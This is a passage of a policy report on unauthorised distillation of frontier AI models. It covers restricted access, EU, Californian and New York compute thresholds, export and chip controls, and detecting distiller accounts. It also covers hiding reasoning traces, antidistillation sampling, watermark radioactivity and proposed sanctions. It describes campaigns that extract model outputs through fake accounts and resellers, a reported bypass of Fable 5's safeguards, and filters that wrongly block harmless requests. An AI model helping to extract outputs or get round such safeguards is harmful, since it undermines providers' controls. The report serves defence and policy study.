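A restricted-access programme avoids the privity problem because the provider knows each customer and has a contract with it. Anthropic keeps its Mythos-class models for approved organisations, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to give vetted users looser limits on security work than the public. Defenders need looser limits because a filter that stops criminals from writing attacks also stops security teams from testing their own systems. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also allows the company to adjust its restrictions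 in contracts with some government customers, if it judges the safeguards adequate.

Negotiated contracts between companies are stronger than standard terms. Variant expects American developers to rely on them more, since courts are less willing to override them. The provider can require a customer to impose the same restrictions on its own users. It can also label information about the model as confidential, which would help with a trade secret claim.

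But vetting can fail. Anthropic said in February 2026 that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and that it had strengthened its checks on all three. An approved user can also pass on what it has received, as happened with Miqu, a model whose weights Mistral had handed over. By contrast, an organisation approved to use a model through an API can leak only its login details or saved answers. The provider can cancel a stolen login, but a thief could do more harm before the provider notices if the login comes with looser safeguards.

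Even perfect vetting would not control other developers. Z.ai came close to Mythos in hacking ability, seemingly without distilling it, so no access agreement for Mythos could have prevented this.

### What these measures still achieve

Contracts and access programmes can be worthwhile if they make copying slower and more expensive. Companies barred from buying Claude directly have to pay resellers, replace accounts and hide their traffic. Alibaba rebuilt its access after Anthropic banned thousands of accounts, but a smaller company might not have managed it. At the prices in the earlier example, however, a large developer would not be deterred even if copying cost several times as much.

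Terms of service also give providers a reason to investigate suspicious accounts and a basis for closing them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about distillation that breaks their terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Sharing can reveal a campaign that looks like ordinary use to each company alone. The same information could later support a prosecution, even if the provider never sues.

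Stricter controls also burden legitimate users. Variant reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters were so strict that they flagged many requests the company considered almost certainly harmless. Restricted-access programmes similarly exclude honest people who can't meet their criteria.

The strongest case for restricted access is that it delays the spread of the newest capabilities. Distillers need many answers from a model, and few outsiders can get them when only approved organisations have access. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months later. Nobody knows how much sooner a rival would have appeared if anyone could have bought access to Mythos. But defenders who used those months to fix flaws in their software kept the benefit after GLM-5.3's weights became public.

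## Where do AI laws and export controls lose sight of copied models?

A law can bind people who never accepted a developer's terms, so in principle it could cover resellers, downloaders and thieves. But every law applies only under certain conditions, such as when training uses a set amount of computing or a product is exported, and a capability can often spread without meeting them.

### The EU AI Act

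The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the organisation that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere, and giving the model away counts as offering it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act when enforcing it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's power to fine providers began in August 2026.

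The duties depend mainly on how much computing went into training. A model that generates text usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Its provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

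Open-weight developers get a partial exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that publishes its weights under a genuinely free and open-source licence can skip the documentation and, if it is outside the EU, need not appoint a representative there. It still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the safety duties by publishing the weights.

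However, those duties stay with the original developer, and most people who modify a downloaded model take on none of their own. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, and the Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet it. By DeepSeek's figures, turning V3 into R1 cost about 6% as much as pre-training V3. An outside company doing the same work on V3's published weights would have fallen far short of the threshold, even though R1 is much better at reasoning than V3.

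The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This power suits distilled models better than any compute threshold does, because it depends on what a model can do. But someone has to notice the model first, and by then its weights may be public. A thief who runs stolen weights in private probably isn't a provider, because they have offered nothing on the EU market.

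### A student below the threshold

Under the guidelines, computing that contributed to a model's capabilities counts toward the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. But the guidelines exclude the computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data or to train a teacher model.

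Suppose a closed model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and uses a trillion weights for each token. Another company trains a smaller model with 60 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then fine-tunes it on 150 billion tokens of the closed model's answers. Alibaba would have obtained about that much text at 1,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses the earlier rule of thumb of about six operations per weight per token for training, and about two for generating answers, because the model doesn't adjust its weights when it answers.

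| Item | Calculation | Operations | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 60 billion × 15 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning it on the answers | 6 × 60 billion × 150 billion | 5.4 × 10²² | Yes |
| Generating the answers | 2 × 1 trillion × 150 billion | 3.0 × 10²³ | Yes, unless the answers are publicly available |
| Training the teacher | Assumed | 5 × 10²⁶ | No |
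| **Total that counts** | | **5.8 × 10²⁴** | |

The student is well below the threshold, although its teacher is fifty times above it. To reach 10²⁵, the company would have to collect and train on nearly 2 trillion tokens of answers, 13 times as many as in the example. It would also struggle to calculate the third line, because closed-model companies rarely disclose their models' sizes.

Leaving out the teacher's training is reasonable, because a teacher can have thousands of students, and counting its training for each would put a model small enough for a phone in the same class as the teacher. The underlying problem is using computing to stand in for capability. The European Commission itself calls computing "an imperfect proxy", and distillation makes it a worse one.

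Some well-known models fall in the same range as the student. By the same formula, training R1 and its base took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so its training passed 10²⁵ operations if Moonshot used more than 16 trillion tokens. It probably did, because the guidelines list much smaller models trained on 36 trillion. If so, Moonshot has the full safety duties when it offers K3 in the EU, but a company that distils K3 into a smaller model may not.

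### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which follows a year later, both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares them. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws are about disclosure, and neither forbids releasing a dangerous model.

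Few open-weight models are likely to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. Even GPT-5 would fall short if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations is right. The student model in the example used about one-seventeenth of the threshold.

New York's law does not cover companies that only host, license or build on other people's models, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also seems not to cover people who fine-tune a downloaded frontier model. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts both the original training and later fine-tuning toward the computing that makes a model a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends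 to use, that much computing, and somebody who adds a few hours of training to another company's model has not used that much.

New York's law also treats theft narrowly. Large developers have to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that immediately discovered a theft might therefore have nothing to report. None of the law's four kinds of incident covers distillation at any scale.

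New York nearly covered distillation. An earlier New York State Senate text defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a computing cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law with a distillation clause in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the clause and a ban on deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley describes both changes as bringing the law closer to California's.

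The distillation clause would have missed many cases. The New York State Senate text defined distillation as supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, helps to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. That definition would have excluded a student model larger than its teacher, and perhaps one trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader. The cost test would have excluded cheap students, and at DeepSeek's prices even pre-training a model like V3 costs only about $5 million. The state would also have had to prove which model was the teacher, which is difficult when the answers came through resellers. Still, the clause tied a developer's duties to the source of a model's abilities, which nothing in the final law does.

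### Export controls on models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country. In January 2025 it extended these controls to some model weights. Exporters would need a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere in the world if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

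Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). But that month BIS announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements in the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports. The controls on model weights appear never to have been tested in practice.

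The export controls on model weights would have missed most copying even if fully enforced. The licence requirement applied only to closed weights, so it left out open-weight models. It also didn't cover distillation, because a foreign customer who distils a model receives its answers rather than its weights. Nor would it have caught theft, since someone stealing weights would not apply for a licence.

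On 12 June 2026 the US government used export control law to restrict access to AI models. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), probably because a login does not show the user's nationality.

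The government was worried about misuse rather than copying. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

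In late June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for releasing them, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised new filters for hacking requests and early access for government testers.

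### What the dates show about Kimi K3

The NSA, CISA and FBI later claimed that Moonshot had used significant data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only a few days before the order of 12 June, and Moonshot began offering K3 on 16 July. The controls kept customers from using Fable 5 for 19 days, about half of the time between the two releases. Customers could still use it for the few days before the order and for 15 days in July before K3 came out.

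Fifteen days is long enough to collect a lot of data. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges that DeepSeek made with Claude in 14 days that July. Fifteen days is a short time to also train on the data, although Moonshot could have kept working on K3 until it published the weights on 27 July.

If the agencies are right, an order that shut down Fable 5 worldwide delayed the copying but did not prevent it. Anthropic's own rules already barred Moonshot from using Claude, so lifting the controls only meant that Moonshot could again reach the model through resellers. Any answers distillers had saved before 12 June stayed usable throughout. Lutnick's published terms do not mention distillation.

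But the agencies may be wrong, since Moonshot denies relying on distillation and Anthropic has not confirmed their claim. If so, the shutdown may even have helped keep Fable 5's abilities out of K3. The dates fit either account, since they show only that Moonshot had enough time to collect the data and that the controls ended before K3 appeared.

### Voluntary arrangements

Other American controls on models depend on companies' consent. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, Gold reports. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external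 auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and none of the Chinese companies accused of distillation signed it.

Evaluators can test a model without its developer's consent when the weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A decision not to test Chinese open-weight models, reported in August 2026, would give up that advantage. Such tests can't undo a release, but defenders can learn from them what attackers can now do.

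### What the rules have in common

These rules attach duties to a known developer, a large training run or a shipped product. When a capability spreads by copying, the new holder may be anonymous, may need only a small training run, and may never put anything on the market. The table also includes a November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, which instead regulates the supply of computing power.

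| Instrument | Trigger | Who has the duties | Where distillation escapes | Where open weights escape | Where leaked weights escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | The provider | The teacher's training does not count | Most people who modify the model have no duties | Private use puts nothing on the market |
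| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The developer | The student can stay below the threshold | Hosts and users are not developers | In New York, a theft is reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Weight controls of January 2025 | Exporting closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | The exporter | Answers are not weights | The rule leaves them out | Thieves do not apply for licences |
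| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access by foreign nationals | Anthropic | Saved answers stay usable | The order names only two closed models | Anthropic cannot switch off a copy it does not host |
| Data-centre rule of November 2026 | Supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing | The data-centre operator | Fine-tuning needs far less computing | Running a model needs far fewer chips | The same |
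| White House accord | A company's signature | Six American companies | The accused distillers did not sign | Users promise nothing | Thieves promise nothing |

These rules suit independent development better than copying, because independent development usually involves a large training run by an identifiable company. But American law may not reach a foreign developer.

### Do controls on chips still bind?

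Every route requires chips, which are much harder to copy than answers or files. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS (2026) repeated this rule in guidance issued on 31 May. Quartz (2026) describes questions at the time about whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. But a company can train a model on chips it rents in somebody else's data centre.

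The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before renting Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reports that operators already supplying this much have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that BIS will decide case by case.

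How much the rule restricts a follower depends on what the follower wants to do. The table shows how long several jobs would take on 750 chips, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier cost example.

| Job | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32B student on 800,000 of R1's answers | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 hours |
| Fine-tuning the student in the threshold example | 5.4 × 10²² | 2 days |
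| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Training Kimi K2.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| Training GPT-5 (Epoch AI's speculative estimate) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |

A company that stays just below the limit can distil as much as it likes into a model it already has, but it can't pre-train a new frontier model in a reasonable time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, likewise told VOA that he expects limits on remote computing to affect mainly the large pre-training runs behind flagship models, and measures against distillation to affect post-training sooner.

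Early reports suggest that this matters to Chinese developers. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. One person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas access. The person said that Chinese data centres could not make up the difference and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could also slip into 2027.

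So far these are forecasts from anonymous sources. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. Some operators will get licences, and US policy has not always become stricter. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that exporters must meet strict conditions, including safeguards on remote access.

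Chinese developers can also adapt to export controls. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Moonshot has looked for computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the American lead to grow in the near term but thinks the shift to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to controls.

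Chip controls therefore most constrain developers that need a new base model or want to serve millions of users. They do much less to restrict capabilities already in published weights. K3 can run on eight to sixteen recent chips, far below the new rule's limit, and a customer outside the restricted countries can rent them without a licence under that rule.

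## Can unauthorised distillation be stopped at the source?

Chip controls do little to stop a company from distilling into a base model it already has, so American developers and officials have also tried to keep distillers from getting the answers they train on. A provider can refuse to serve distillers, make its answers less useful for training, or mark them so that it can recognise a model trained on them. The government can also punish the distillers it identifies.

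### Checking who is asking

Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check. The September advisory by American security agencies also recommends stronger identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. These checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive to create, but they can't show what a verified customer does with the answers. They also require honest customers to hand over personal documents.

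A second defence is to look for patterns across many accounts, because a provider can rarely tell the purpose of a single request. The agencies tell providers to look for accounts that run without pause, new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can act against the whole network. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

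Some honest customers fit the same patterns. A software company may leave AI agents running overnight, and fifty colleagues may send similar requests and pay with the same card.

### What a small error rate means

Because honest accounts far outnumber fraudulent ones, even an accurate detector can flag many innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and its detector flags 95% of the fraudulent ones. The table compares 25,000 fraudulent accounts, about the number in each of Anthropic's first two disclosures, with 273, the number Z.ai used in one ten-day campaign.

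| Honest accounts flagged by mistake | Number flagged by mistake | Honest share of all flagged accounts (25,000 fraudulent) | Honest share of all flagged accounts (273 fraudulent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 81% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 30% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 4% | 79% |

With an error rate of 0.1% and 273 fraudulent accounts, the detector flags about 39 honest customers for every fraudulent account it catches. If the provider closed every flagged account, 10,000 honest customers would lose access. If it instead asked them to verify their identity, and the check wrongly rejected one honest person in 100, only about 100 would lose access. The figure of 100 assumes that the detector and the identity check make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic for customers in countries where identity documents are hard to verify.

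Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its new filters, but the French reports suggest that this is the rate per request, not per account. At exactly 0.1%, a customer who sends 1,000 ordinary requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. A block is a nuisance for a person typing questions, but it could interrupt an agent partway through a long task.

### Hiding the reasoning

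Providers have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. Claude now gives customers only a summary of its reasoning. This makes distillation less effective, but the earlier Llama experiment showed that it can still work.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has also restricted what customers can do with the protected record, or trace, of Claude's reasoning. With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the conversation that came before the reasoning. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can't read the newer models' traces. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace. Two filters screen for requests that try to extract the reasoning.

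Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, gives the measure as the number of reasoning tokens extracted. No outside body has audited the result, and Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects on its own platform. According to Clubic, the company admits it doesn't know how long the protections will hold.

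Even a 99% reduction might leave enough data for a large campaign. Alibaba made at least 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months, and 1% of that is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The comparison is rough because many of Alibaba's exchanges probably yielded no usable reasoning. The same cut would hurt a smaller campaign more, reducing Xiaomi's 400,000 requests to 4,000.

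The filters also make distillation more expensive. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude writes no response. In the earlier cost example, 800,000 questions cost $2,000 and the responses $176,000. Suppose the filters block 99 of every 100 attempts, so the distiller has to send 100 times as many questions to get the same number of responses. If the provider charges only for the question in each blocked request, the total rises from $178,000 to $376,000. If it charges as much for a blocked request as for an answered one, the total is $17.8 million. Both totals exceed the $294,000 DeepSeek says it spent on turning V3 into R1, so a company with its own reinforcement learning programme might no longer save money by distilling. Higher prices don't deter a distiller that pays with stolen cards.

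Measures against distillation also burden honest customers. They may pay for requests that Anthropic blocked by mistake, and some developers have had to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier parts of a conversation. Customers who can't see the model's full reasoning are also less likely to find where an answer went wrong. Anthropic says it has turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation, giving up revenue that only a successful company can afford to lose.

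### Answers that make poor training data

A provider can also keep answering a suspected distiller but subtly alter the answers to make them less useful for training, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. The milder options keep the information correct but vary the style, shorten the reasoning or reach the conclusion by a different path. Another option is to send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when such changes occur, since they might otherwise test a weakened model and publish misleading results.

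Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) developed a more precise method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. It changes how the teacher picks each token, using the score

s(x) = log p(x) / T + λ Δ(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability for token x and T is the temperature. Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would do on a set of problems if it trained on that token, and λ sets how much weight Δ(x) gets. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it calculates Δ with its own small stand-in model.

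Suppose T is 1 and the teacher can continue a solution in three ways: two sound ones, with probabilities of 54% and 45%, and a mistake, with a probability of 1%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the other two, the probabilities become 30%, 68% and 1.5%. The teacher now usually picks the sound continuation that teaches the student less, but it also makes the mistake about one and a half times as often. Raising λ protects the teacher better but makes its answers worse.

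Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, including GSM8K, using a teacher with 7 billion weights. Students trained on the altered traces did considerably worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. The method therefore reduced the students' performance more than the teacher's, at least for small models. It also requires extra computing, because the stand-in model has to help score every token.

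The advisory also suggests differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to a model's outputs to limit what anyone can learn from them. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate.

A provider could alter everyone's answers or only those of suspected distillers. Altering everyone's would make the product worse for all customers. Altering only suspects' answers spares most people, but it is worse than a ban for those wrongly flagged, because they don't know anything is wrong. A programmer can complain about a closed account but may put weakened code into use without noticing. People who use a proxy reseller only because they can't buy Claude in their country face the same risk, since their requests may be mixed with a distiller's.

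### Marks that show where a student learned

Watermarking may help to prove that distillation took place, though it doesn't prevent it. In a common method, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each new token. It then slightly raises the probability of the tokens in one half, called the green half. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect more green tokens than chance would produce. Google tested its own watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no drop in users' quality ratings, so a watermark can have very little effect on honest users.

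Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the tokens the watermark favours, an effect they call "radioactivity". With access to the student's weights, they could detect this effect with high confidence (p < 10⁻⁵) even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

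A simplified version of the test shows how such a weak trace can become strong evidence. Unmarked text should contain about 50% green tokens. If g of N tokens are green, the distance from chance, measured in standard deviations, is

z = (g − N/2) / √(N/4)

If a student writes 51% green tokens, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a z of 0.6, which could easily occur by chance. A sample of 100,000 gives 6.3, and chance would produce a result that high less than once in a billion tests. These figures hold only if the tokens are independent, so a real test has to allow for repeated phrases.

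In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues tested a case that Sander and colleagues had not, where the student's developer tries to hide the use of the teacher. They found that the developer could remove the inherited watermark and keep what the student had learned. The lack of a watermark therefore doesn't rule out unauthorised distillation, and finding one doesn't prove misconduct, since the student could have learned it from watermarked text that other people had published.

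Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that American models' watermarks had turned up in many Chinese models, MeriTalk reports. No developer appears to have published a test that supports this. Bessent may have been referring loosely to models that identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model can learn to do this from ordinary web pages.

### Sharing what each company sees

The agencies recommend that developers, cloud platforms and services that combine many models share internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns to catch campaigns spread over several providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

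AI companies share less information about distillation than they could because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information, but that companies' lawyers, who would have to judge each case, will be cautious. In 2014, American regulators announced that antitrust law should not stand in the way of sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote that protection into law a year later. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked regulators for a similar statement on distillation.

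Such protection would need limits, because competitors that can discuss suspicious customers might also discuss prices or shut out a legitimate rival. A shared blacklist could also turn one company's mistake into a ban from every major provider.

Two bills deal with this side of the problem. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced one on 23 July to help companies work together against model theft and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal in the House that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and then write voluntary standards for preventing them. Neither bill appears to have become law.

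### Penalties promised and penalties imposed

The White House memo of 23 April said the administration would tell AI companies about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. The September advisory partly met the first and third of these commitments. The fourth committed the government only to considering penalties.

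Bessent went further on 21 July, saying that the government could sanction distillers. The next day he threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. Bessent's condition is awkward because American courts haven't settled whether distillation takes anyone's intellectual property.

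China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations while arguing that companies in both countries distil widely, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Martindale reports that China also promised countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to hold back China's AI industry.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student magazine article, was still calling for such listings.

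Two bills in Congress would require the Commerce Department to investigate who has been distilling American closed models and to publish a list of offenders. One is Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The other is the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), which Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim wrote with two colleagues. The bills differ on what happens after the list is published.

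| | Huizenga (House) | Hagerty and Kim (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the investigation | 180 days | 180 days |
| Entity List | A committee of government departments votes on each company | Commerce must add every company identified |
| Freezing of property and transactions | The President may order it | The President must order it |
| Way out | The government can decide not to act | The President can waive a penalty after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |
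| Last recorded step | Committee approved an amended version on 22 April | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |

The last row draws on *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), from the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, and on the government's record of the Senate bill, filed under its full title, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. Supporters hoped to add the Huizenga bill to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers had not agreed on the final defence bill in late November, and the export proposals that Kasanmascheff describes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* are about chips. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

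Just Security prefers optional penalties because a government can then offer to withhold a sanction in exchange for better behaviour. The Senate bill's waiver preserves some of that bargaining power. But seven months of warnings without a listing show why some senators want to force a decision.

The Senate bill defines an attack very broadly, covering both fraud and simply breaking a provider's ban on using outputs to train another model. The rule applies to distillers from any foreign country but exempts American companies. A British start-up that signed up under its own name, paid with its own card, and trained a small model on Claude's answers in breach of the terms would therefore face the same mandatory listing as a foreign company with thousands of fake accounts.

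Investigators could also infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and timing. But the same signals flag honest customers in the earlier example, and a mistake here would have far worse consequences. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports sanctions in principle but recommends a narrower definition of the offence, stronger standards of evidence and protection for legitimate research.

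Sanctions would affect American companies as well. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers were linked to a sanctioned company. A start-up that built its product on a Chinese open-weight model might not know whether it could keep paying the developer for support. Just Security recommends transition periods and general permissions to limit this damage.

### Has it slowed anyone down?

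The best evidence that the defences work is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month. Two people familiar with the matter said it had not done so, and one of them attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's development.

All the sources are anonymous, and neither company confirmed their accounts. GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model that GLM-5.4 builds on, so it could be late for ordinary engineering reasons. The overseas data-centre rule can't explain much of the delay, which began before the rule took effect on 19 November, but it will make later delays much harder to attribute.

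Moonshot's releases don't show an obvious slowdown yet. K3.1 Pro came out less than four months after K3 and had a shorter lag at release. Moonshot may have gathered the data for K3.1 Pro before the strongest protections arrived, in which case the effect would appear only in its next models.

Distillers have also moved to other teachers. Reuters' source said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Anthropic saw Z.ai do something similar while Z.ai was developing GLM-5.3. After giving up on Fable, Z.ai chose its other teachers because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

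With this displacement, a 99% reduction at Anthropic could be a much smaller reduction overall. A distiller needs only one good teacher, and the second-best may do almost as well. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, students stopped benefiting from better teachers beyond a certain point. Meta also publishes the weights of some of its models, including Muse Glimmer, and anyone with the weights can collect outputs on their own computers without an account.

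If all the major providers protected their newest models equally well, distillers would have to switch to older or weaker ones, and their student models would learn less. Google and Meta would have to match Anthropic's defences and accept the same lost revenue and inconvenience to customers. Each company has a reason to leave this to the others, which is an argument for common standards.

### Logs and published answers

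Identity checks and pattern detection don't stop distillation from purchased chat logs, because the conversations are genuine. If the owner of a coding application saved a programmer's sessions with Claude and sold them, the programmer would pass an identity check and the pattern of requests would look normal.

Only defences that stay with the text can help in this case. The provider can hide the full reasoning so that the log doesn't contain it, and a watermark in the text might survive in a model trained on the log. But a coding session also records every command the model ran and every correction it made, and a student model can learn from those even without the reasoning. The provider couldn't hide them without making the product useless to the programmer.

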